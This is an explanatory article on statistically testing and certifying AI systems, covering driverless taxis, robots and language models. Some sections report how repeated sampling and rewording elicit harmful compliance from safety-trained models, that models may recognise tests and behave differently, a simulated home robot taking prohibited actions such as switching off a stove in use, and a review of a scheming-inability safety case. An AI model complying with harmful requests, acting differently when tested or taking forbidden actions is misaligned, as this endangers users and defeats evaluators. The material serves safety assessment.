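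Correcting each fault as it appears tends to bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a command and control system whose engineers corrected faults this way. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

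A good record on earlier projects is only limited evidence that the next system will be reliable. If a development method has succeeded on all of n projects, and the observer knew nothing about its success rate beforehand, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92 percent, which is far too low when the aim is to be nearly certain that a system almost never fails.

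The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. Readers often took the 1993 argument to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, and the doubts are then about the test equipment and the oracle, meaning the people or programs that judge the outputs. If the oracle misses half of all failures, for example, the bound after n tests with no observed failures is 6/n instead of 3/n, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

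IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Both papers from 1993 dealt with conventional software, but the arithmetic applies to anything that engineers test without looking inside. They can run enough tests with little trouble on a parcel sorter that is allowed one mistake in 1,000. The number of tests becomes a problem when failures must be extremely rare because they kill people. In those cases, engineers of conventional software can at least add evidence from the design and the code.

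### What prior evidence adds

Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) argues that this is risky for very safe systems. Most assessors cannot justify a complete distribution, so they pick a mathematically convenient one, which introduces unchecked assumptions. When the tests produce few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

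Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior distribution. For example, the assessor might say "I am 90 percent confident that this car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver". Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the tests, so the resulting conclusion also holds for all the others.

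Let ε be the target failure rate per mile, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and b the larger rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If the system drives n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior is the one that puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above b. Under this prior, the odds that the rate is below b after those n miles are the prior odds, θ/(1 − θ), multiplied by approximately e^((b − ε)n).

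In the RAND example, b is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. With 90 percent prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the miles driven only have to raise them by a factor of 2.1.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
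| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the mileage needed to a quarter of the RAND figure, while a sceptical assessor needs considerably more than RAND's method requires.

If one death occurs, the assessor also has to state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since even a perfect driving program can't prevent a tyre from bursting. Zhao and colleagues suggest one death in 10^15 miles as an illustration. The least favourable prior then puts the safe car at that rate, because a death would be strong evidence that the car isn't the safe one. With 90 percent prior confidence, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. An assessor who kept using the prior that was worst for a run without deaths would calculate only about 500 million miles, and would wrongly think that figure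 conservative.

Zhao and colleagues say the prior confidence can come from safety subsystems that are simple enough for conventional verification, such as one that stops the car, and from simulation and experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis, because a short test can't correct them. The learned part of the car is hard to explain and so offers little of that basis, which means the car needs more testing.

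Poor records of failures can also undermine the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record the four failures but not their types. They show that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

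### A rare condition in 30,000 trips

These calculations all concern the average failure rate over every condition of use. A good average can hide a serious weakness, as with the pedestrian detector at night, and random tests may not reveal it. Suppose a driverless taxi meets a flooded underpass on 1 trip in 10,000 and fails half the time, so that it fails for this reason on 1 trip in 20,000. In 30,000 random test trips, the company should expect 1.5 such failures, but the chance that it sees none is (1 − 1/20,000)^30,000, or about 22 percent.

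If the taxi has no other weakness, the company can then report 30,000 clean trips and a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That claim is true, since the real rate is 1 in 20,000. The company then opens a service with 500,000 trips a week. Its taxis meet a flooded underpass about 50 times a week and fail in about 25 of those cases.

A slice is a describable subset of cases, such as trips with a flooded underpass, on which testers measure performance separately. The taxi succeeds on 99.995 percent of all trips but on only 50 percent of trips in this slice. Because the slice makes up only 0.01 percent of trips, failing on every trip in it would lower the overall success rate only to 99.99 percent.

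Reviewing the test trips closely might not help either. In 30,000 trips the taxi meets about three flooded underpasses, with only a 5 percent chance of meeting none. About 78 percent of clean runs therefore include at least one flood that the taxi handled correctly, and an engineer who reviewed those trips could easily conclude that the taxi copes with floods.

The company would need 1.5 million trips without a failure, or three weeks of the full service, to show by random testing that it would have less than one failure a week. Ten deliberate tests in flooded underpasses would expose the weakness with 99.9 percent probability, but someone would first have to think of testing there.

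### Failures and situations not yet seen

Now suppose the taxi has 100 such weaknesses, each as rare and as serious as the flood. The 30,000 test trips produce about 150 failures. On average, 22 of the weaknesses cause no failure during the tests, 33 cause exactly one, and the other 45 cause two or more. The company sees the failures that occurred, but wants to know how many future failures the 22 missed weaknesses will cause.

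The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next case belongs to a kind not yet seen. If N₁ kinds appeared exactly once in n cases, that probability is about N₁/n. The reason is that removing one case from the sample leaves none of its kind only if that case was the sole example. This is true of N₁ of the n cases, so a new case should be the first of its kind about that often.

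Here the estimate is 33/30,000, or 0.11 percent of trips. The true figure is the same, because each of the 22 hidden weaknesses causes a failure on 1 trip in 20,000. At 500,000 trips a week, the company should expect about 550 failures a week from causes its tests never revealed.

To use the estimate this way, engineers have to know which failures share a cause. If they treat all 150 as unrelated, N₁ is 150 and the estimate rises to 0.5 percent. If they group them under a few broad labels such as "wet road", no label has exactly one failure and the estimate falls to zero. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how accurately engineers can explain the failures, and such explanations are hard to obtain for a learned model.

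Testers can also apply the method to situations, which they can classify without explaining any failures. If 600 classes of situation each appeared on exactly one of the 30,000 trips, about 2 percent of future trips, or 10,000 a week, will involve a class that the tests missed. The taxi may handle nearly all of these trips, since the method estimates only how often new situations arise. The estimate again depends on how testers define the classes. If they describe each trip in enough detail, every trip is unique and the estimate is 100 percent.

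How quickly this unseen share shrinks depends on the distribution of rare situations. In a closed environment with 1,000 equally common kinds of situation, 10,000 trips reduce it to less than 0.005 percent. An open environment may have a heavy tail, meaning a large number of rare kinds that together make up a substantial share of all cases. In one standard mathematical form of such a tail, the unseen share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trips. If it is 2 percent after 30,000 trips, the company needs 120,000 trips to reach 1 percent and 12 million to reach 0.1 percent. With a still heavier tail, in which the share is inversely proportional to the fifth root, halving it takes 32 times as many trips.

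Testers can tell which case they are in by recalculating N₁/n as the trips accumulate. If the ratio falls slowly, random testing will need a very large number of further trips to find the remaining kinds of situation.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Evaluators often test a language model for dangerous behaviour on about a thousand queries, while people send widely used models billions of queries a day. Even if all thousand answers are acceptable, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries.

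*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. Evaluators who record one answer per query see only refusals, but the elicitation probabilities show which queries came closest to producing the behaviour.

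Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of producing a failure, and a larger set of queries will usually contain some with even higher ones. To forecast how high, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly once the score is high enough, under fairly general conditions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

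For example, suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the most dangerous query is then 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, among 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 2,400 among 100,000.

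Jones and colleagues tested the method on large sets of machine-written queries that sought dangerous information from several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. They also tested a simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries. Its forecasts were too low in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

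This is a clear improvement, but a developer who relies on one forecast still has about a one-in-three chance of underestimating the danger. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any answer that would help a malicious user. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were right 75 percent of the time.

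They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries, which can be high even when no single query is especially likely to produce one. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.3 percent.

The step that takes the most computation is measuring a tiny elicitation probability by asking the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why a few answers are not enough by putting 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74 percent at least once when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant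 of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

Importance sampling can estimate a low failure rate with fewer tests than ordinary sampling. Testers alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose that 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and that each of those is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model without a failure would only have shown that the rate was below about 6 in 1,000.

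The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside researchers usually lack for commercial models. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and the estimate is too low if that model overlooks some of them.

Angell and colleagues also had a model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from less than one in a million to 19 percent. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another.

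Tests on a large set of wordings can still support a forecast. The researchers randomly chose 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests and used them to predict the worst risks among the rest with good accuracy. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests. If they split it by wording rather than by request, as their description suggests, almost every request in the remaining 70 percent also had a version in the 30 percent they used. That would make the task easier than predicting how a model will respond to new kinds of requests.

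Jones and colleagues likewise drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. All the estimates in this section, from the 3/n bound onwards, assume that test and deployment queries share a source. This assumption is especially doubtful for misuse, because people can change their approach after a refusal. Developers can reduce the mismatch by updating the forecast with recent queries after release. If the queries then change, the forecast may be far too low, and developers will not be able to tell from the original test results.

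## Testing conditions that the sample leaves out

Random tests seldom include conditions as rare as a flooded underpass, and they can't include a city the taxi company has not yet entered. Engineers deal with rare conditions by deliberately looking for failures. For new environments, they have to infer a model's performance from its results elsewhere, and such inferences are much less reliable than the calculations for random samples.

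### Simulation

A simulator computes what a car's sensors would record in an invented situation and how that situation would change as the car acts. Testers can flood a simulated underpass fifty times, a centimetre deeper each time, without endangering anyone. They can also put the same pedestrian at the same kerb with and without an umbrella, a controlled comparison that recorded images rarely allow.

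A simulator contains only what its makers put in. If they modelled floodwater as a flat grey surface, tests cannot show whether a taxi would mistake the reflection of a street lamp for the lamp. In Wiesbrock's railway model, cars never slow down for a crossing, so tests cannot show how a train's detector handles a driver who brakes late.

Tests on real roads don't have this limitation, but they have others. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the value of a simulation depends on its fidelity and assumptions, while the value of a physical test depends on how many scenarios it covers and how long it lasts. Testers can therefore simulate many scenarios and repeat some of the runs on a test track. If the results match, they have some reason to trust the simulator for similar runs, but not for conditions it leaves out.

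### Searching with a severity score

Even a fast simulator can't work through trillions of combinations, so testers often let a program choose the next run, using a severity score that measures how close each run came to a failure. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the score is the smallest gap between the pedestrian and the car. In the first run the gap is 4 metres, which a random test would record simply as a pass. The program makes the pedestrian step out slightly later, and the gap shrinks to 3 metres. It then delays the pedestrian further and also varies the walking speed until the car hits the pedestrian.

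*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes two searches of this kind for agents that learn by trial and error. One adjusted the situation to minimize the agent's expected reward. The other trained a second model on earlier runs to predict which situations were most likely to cause a failure, and tested those first. Within minutes, the searches found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether.

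Some agents navigated mazes as well as people on average, but they never reached the goal in certain mazes, even after the researchers removed many of the walls. A person listing hazards by hand would be unlikely to include an easy maze.

A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence of safety, because a better search might find one. Kohli and colleagues note that many image models seemed robust against weak attacks but got essentially nothing right against stronger ones. The results also depend on what the search scores. A program that looks for small gaps between cars and pedestrians would find a taxi blocking an ambulance only by chance.

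For some narrow properties, engineers can replace the search with a proof. Kohli and colleagues also describe interval bound propagation, in which engineers let every pixel of an image vary within a small range and calculate the resulting range of values at each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for any other label, no image within those limits can change the answer. The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so the proof can fail even when the property holds. In 2019 such methods did not scale easily to large networks. They also cover only slight changes to particular images, which excludes a change as large as adding an umbrella.

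Finding a failure by searching for it doesn't show how often it will happen on the road. If 40 of 100 guided runs end in a collision, that proportion reflects how well the search works. To estimate the failure's rate, testers also need to know how often the conditions that cause it occur. In the table by Kuwajima and colleagues, 10 percent of images show rainy nights. If further tests show that the detector misses 30 percent of pedestrians on rainy nights, and pedestrians are spread across conditions as the images are, those nights add 3 percentage points to its overall miss rate. If the detector instead misses pedestrians only under a flickering lamp on a rainy night, testers know only that the failure adds at most 10 percentage points, because the table has no entry for flickering lamps.

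### Turning found failures back into a rate

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on language models, lets testers choose tests deliberately and still estimate the failure rate in use. Let f(x) be the probability that situation x occurs in use, and g(x) the probability that the testers select it. After n tests, they estimate the failure rate by adding up f(x)/g(x) for every failed test and dividing the sum by n.

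The taxi meets a flooded underpass on 1 trip in 10,000 and fails in half of those floods. If the company runs 1,000 tests, 500 of them with a flood, it might see 250 failures, all in floods. Each failure is weighted by the share of real trips with a flood divided by the share of tests with one, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 250 × 0.0002/1,000, which is the correct 1 in 20,000. The margin of error is about 9 percent of the estimate at 95 percent confidence. The company would need about 10 million random trips to match that precision.

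This precision applies only to floods. The other 500 tests took place on dry roads, which make up nearly all real trips, so a single failure there would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate by 1 in 500, forty times the whole contribution from floods. Even if none of those 500 tests fails, the testers can conclude only that the failure rate on dry roads is below about 0.6 percent. Importance sampling lets testers measure a known danger with fewer tests, but they still need a large random sample to bound the risk from everything else.

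The result also depends on f(x). If floods really occur on 1 trip in 2,000, the company has underestimated the failure rate fivefold, and more tests with the same weights will not correct the error. Angell and colleagues avoided this difficulty because a language model assigns a calculable probability to every answer it can give, but nobody has such figures for street conditions.

### Checking one output against another

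All these methods need an oracle to recognise a failure. Metamorphic testing does not, and it can check relations other than an unchanged output. For example, nobody can say exactly how far a car should steer for a given camera image, but mirroring the image should mirror the steering. If the model steers 4 degrees left for the original and 1 degree right for the mirror image, at least one answer is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

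The expected relation between the two outputs can also be wrong. Traffic in a mirrored image of a British street keeps to the right, and a model trained in Britain may have good reason to treat that image differently. The share of pairs that disagree is also not a failure rate, because a model passes if it makes the same mistake on both inputs, and the altered inputs may never occur in use.

In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. They added two ordinary words to the instructions that named no object, direction or action and should have made no difference. One model's success rate fell by 76 percentage points. The simulator served as an oracle because it could check whether the robot had completed its task, but a tester without an oracle could have compared the robot's movements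 with and without the extra words.

Users of LIBERO-Plus, a published benchmark that varies conditions such as camera angle and lighting, had already reported a similar fault. The benchmark's software also appended the settings for these conditions to 85 percent of the instructions, so a request to put soup in a basket ended in a string of numbers. When Ide and colleagues removed this text and retested ten models, one model's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 7.3 to 59.0 percent. Anyone who read the original score as a measure of sensitivity to lighting or camera angle would have misunderstood the model's weakness.

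### Models with the same score

Engineers usually choose between models by comparing their scores on a test set, but models with equal scores can behave differently in other conditions. Training can produce many different parameter settings that fit the data equally well. For example, one detector may recognise pedestrians by their outline and another partly by the pavement beneath them, and both methods work on ordinary pictures. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test set do not determine everything the engineers want from the model.

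In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) summarised experiments that they and their colleagues first reported in 2020. The team trained fifty image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the training images. The classifiers did almost equally well on the standard test, but on some tests using images with blur, pixelation and similar damage, their scores varied by orders of magnitude more. The seed also affected how well eye-scan models worked with a new type of camera and how well skin-condition models worked on different skin types.

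This is another reason test results support claims only about the version tested. A team that retrains its detector and gets the same test score has not shown that the new version behaves like the old one at dusk.

Ide and colleagues give a recent example of the same problem, though a looser one because their models also differ in design and training. In six of the ten tasks in a standard test of robot arms, the object to be picked up always starts in the same place, within half a centimetre of where it started in the training demonstrations. The researchers moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75 percent of the time, so that the task was clearly possible. They also varied how many movements each robot made before looking at the scene again.

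| Model | Movements between looks | Success, standard positions | Success, moved object |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 30 (default) | 99.0% | 22.3% |
| X-VLA | 10 | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0.5 | 50 (default) | 85.7% | 40.2% |
| π0.5 | 10 | 98.2% | 89.5% |

X-VLA and π0.5 score almost equally on the standard test when they make ten movements between observations, but their scores differ by 67 percentage points once the object has moved. At their default settings, X-VLA scores 13 points higher on the standard test, but π0.5 does better with the moved object. A buyer who relied on the standard test would therefore choose the model that does worse when a carton is in a slightly different place.

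Further training can create the same gap, and a team that checks only the standard score would miss it. The researchers trained π0.5 further on individual tasks. On one task, its standard score stayed at 100 percent while its success rate with the moved object fell from 93.3 to 34.7 percent.

### Predicting accuracy in a new environment

Engineers could run fewer tests in a new environment if accuracy in the old one reliably predicted accuracy there. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained thousands of image models, tested each on images like those it was trained on and on images from a different source, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They used the stretched probit scale, on which 50 percent is 0, 84.1 percent is 1 and 97.7 percent is 2.

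On this scale, the models' scores lay close to a straight line. If moving to the new environment lowers every model's score by half a unit, for instance, a model with 84.1 percent accuracy drops to 69.1 percent, and one with 97.7 percent drops to 93.3 percent. For 1,060 models tested on a re-creation of a well-known image collection, the line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the new scores. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4 percent.

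These results are encouraging for engineers who want to improve a model, because progress on the old test usually meant progress on the new one. They are less useful for predicting how accurate a model will be in an unfamiliar place. Engineers have to test several models in the new environment before they can draw the line, so the method can't predict accuracy in a city from which nobody has data.

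Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one dataset, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95 percent accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on samples from the new one. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently.

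A prediction that is good overall can also be wrong for most cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a source that had contributed no training data. Models that did better on the familiar images generally did better on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a large subset of the new images in which this correlation was as negative as possible. It found a subset of 55,000 images (77 percent of the total) with a correlation of −0.60. On these images, the models that did better on the familiar images tended to do worse, but the overall correlation hid this because those models did better on the remaining 16,433.

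The researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on others, to answer the objection that an algorithm told to find a bad subset will always find one. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, while in a collection of photographs and drawings the algorithm found a subset of only about 6 percent of the images where the correlation was clearly negative. The X-ray subset also made some medical sense, because models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But the algorithm needs the correct answers for the new images, so a hospital can't use it to identify such patients before testing the models there.

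In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model's success on one unfamiliar test set predicts its success on another. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. The largest OPT model in the study scored 96.1 percent on pairs like those it was trained on, 86.0 percent on one unfamiliar collection, and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would give 50 percent.

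Better models tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers then compared the score of each saved version of a model with the score that its ordinary accuracy would predict. They checked whether versions that beat the prediction on one collection also beat it on another. In some cases they did, in others they tended to fall short of it, and the pattern varied from model to model. All the models had at most 32 billion parameters and performed a single task, so the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. But the study shows why a good result on one unfamiliar test is not a good reason to expect the same on the next.

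Other researchers look for better predictors. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compared measures taken from image models on familiar data. Ordinary measures such as accuracy only weakly predicted how useful a model's internal features would be for classifying new kinds of object. Some measures of how the model arranges images internally predicted this better. These measures could help a team choose which model to adapt, but they do not yet predict a detector's miss rate in a new city.

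Researchers have also proposed ways to estimate a model's accuracy on new images without knowing the correct answers, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing them. A simple one is to run two models on the same images. At least one model is wrong whenever their answers differ, so frequent disagreement is a warning. As with a metamorphic test, matching answers may both contain the same mistake.

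### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Homes are a hard test for such predictions because no two are alike. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced one of the two models in the table above, reports the most encouraging evidence. Robots were given chores, such as moving dishes to the sink, in three real homes that had contributed no training data, and they succeeded consistently in all three.

The developers also trained versions on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations, even though each version saw the same amount of data. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes. Varied training data can apparently make up for much of the unfamiliarity of a new home.

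Still, three homes are a small sample. Testing more chores in each home doesn't make up for testing so few homes, because all the chores in one home share its layout and lighting. If the developers had picked the homes at random, three successes out of three would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the robot would cope in at least 37 percent of homes.

A larger simulated test, reported in *HomeLoop* (2026), gave a worse result. The language model Gemma controlled a household robot and connected devices in one main house and then in ten others. The researchers used only combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Gemma succeeded in 73 of 174 combinations, or 42.0 percent, compared with the 60.3 percent expected from its results in the main house for the same mix of tasks. Of the 11 tasks it had completed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other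 home.

In the new homes, Gemma also failed in a way that it never had in the main house. It took a prohibited action in 15 runs, and in seven of the eight homes where researchers tested the cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. Researchers could not have predicted this kind of failure by adjusting the success rate from the main house.

Unfamiliar tasks can be as difficult for a robot as unfamiliar homes. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), the best of four robot models trained on 300 simulated tasks completed 9.6 percent of the multi-step tasks from its training and 4.4 percent of new ones.

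Testing can cover more environments if several sites share it. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities and institutes compared seven robot models in more than 600 real trials, choosing their own tasks and surroundings. The resulting ranking was more accurate than those from conventional tests at a central site. A ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but even the top-ranked model may fail too often to be useful.

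Developers also report striking individual successes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's model got a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry data for that robot. One success proves that a model can do a task, but people who rely on the model also need to know how often it fails.

### The ceiling and the floor

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both for current language models. Their 544 questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that have different names, layouts or details. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times.

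The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, and each solved at least one question in every family. The stricter measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

The measure turns small differences on single tries into large ones on whole families of questions. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six tries, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is one in three. If it answers the other three questions perfectly, its score for the family is still one in three. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 behind on whole families, though about four of those points came from refusals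 to answer.

Repeating a question and varying it reveal different weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would answer correctly on all 16 tries only 70 percent of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Asking again would hardly help a user with one of those questions, and a tester who repeated only the other questions would miss the problem.

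The variants also show that a model can answer one question correctly and still fail on a similar one. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, compared with 11 to the other three questions combined. The researchers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic. A tester of the date function could check one day in place of many because the rule treated those days alike, but these models can treat questions differently even when people consider them alike.

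Giving the models more time to reason did not solve the problem. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for whole families fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on questions about images.

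The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, and nobody knows how often such questions come up in practice, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for everyday use. "Easy for people" also allows for some human error. People were right 90.8 percent of the time on the original questions, and the researchers did not test them on the variants or on repeated tries.

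The study does show what someone certifying a model would have to measure. One success proves a ceiling, the claim that a model can do a task. A floor is the claim that it does the task every time, which one failure disproves and no finite number of successes can fully prove. A certificate can therefore give only a probability of success, for a stated source of cases and a stated set of repetitions and changes.

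Certifiers could draw cases at random from real use, write variants of each, and count a case as passed only if the model gets every variant right on every try. The bounds for random sampling then apply to whole cases, so collecting more answers per case does not tighten them. A model that passed 300 cases without a failure would probably fail on fewer than 1 percent of cases by this standard. Even a perfect score on 136 randomly drawn cases would be consistent with a failure rate of about 2 percent.

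Such a certificate is also valid only if the model behaves in use as it does in a test. Recent language models often identify their input as a probable test, and if this changes their behaviour, the test is a different environment from use even when the questions are the same.

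## Releasing a model with limits, monitoring and records

A company has to decide whether to release a model while many of its conditions of use remain untested. The taxi company's 30,000 test trips, for example, included only about three flooded underpasses and may have included no dirty lenses. The company can limit where and how the taxis operate, watch for conditions outside those limits, and keep records in case something goes wrong. It explains why it thinks these measures are enough in an assurance case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers often call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

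### An assurance case for a driverless taxi

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is the test results and other records that establish facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The taxi company starts with a claim precise enough to disprove: version 14 of the driving software, in cars with the current cameras and radar, will strand or endanger passengers on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000. The claim applies to the mapped streets of one city, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, by day or under street lighting, without snow, for six months after release. It does not cover deaths, because 30,000 trips would be far too few to test a claim about them.

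The company then divides the claim into three parts. The taxi must drive well under the stated conditions, detect when those conditions end, and then stop safely. The 30,000 trips without a failure are the evidence that it drives well. To test detection, engineers drove into snow, covered a camera or deleted part of the map. The company tested stopping in trials on a closed track. All three parts are necessary, because a taxi that drives well in rain but cannot detect snow will eventually drive in snow.

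The company assumes that the test trips had the same mix of streets, hours and weather as the service will have, that its staff recognised every failure, and that the taxis in service run the version it tested. It names a person to check each assumption and sets a date for the check.

Finally, the company lists the events after which the case is no longer valid, such as a new software version, a different camera, an extension to a district with trams, and the end of the six months. The list also needs a limit on failures in service. If the taxis failed on exactly 1 trip in 10,000, the company would expect five failures in the first 50,000 trips, with only a 3 percent chance of seeing ten or more. If they failed three times as often, that chance would be 93 percent. Ten failures in 50,000 trips would therefore be a reasonable signal to withdraw the taxis and review the case.

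Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise insist that an operator keep checking the safety requirements during use and log any violation that would invalidate the case. This is harder when the model belongs to someone else. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier of a language model may change it without notice, so a company that builds on it can't assume it is still using the model it assessed.

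### What outside reviewers found missing

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an external review of it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish it, but found that it lacked several things a release decision would need.

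They could not tell exactly which system the case covered. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model together with its memory, tools and safeguards. The taxi company would create a similar ambiguity if it did not specify whether its system included the remote operators. The setting, "internal deployment", was also unclear. It could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

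The case had no defined risk target either, because it did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Google DeepMind listed doubts about its own argument but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

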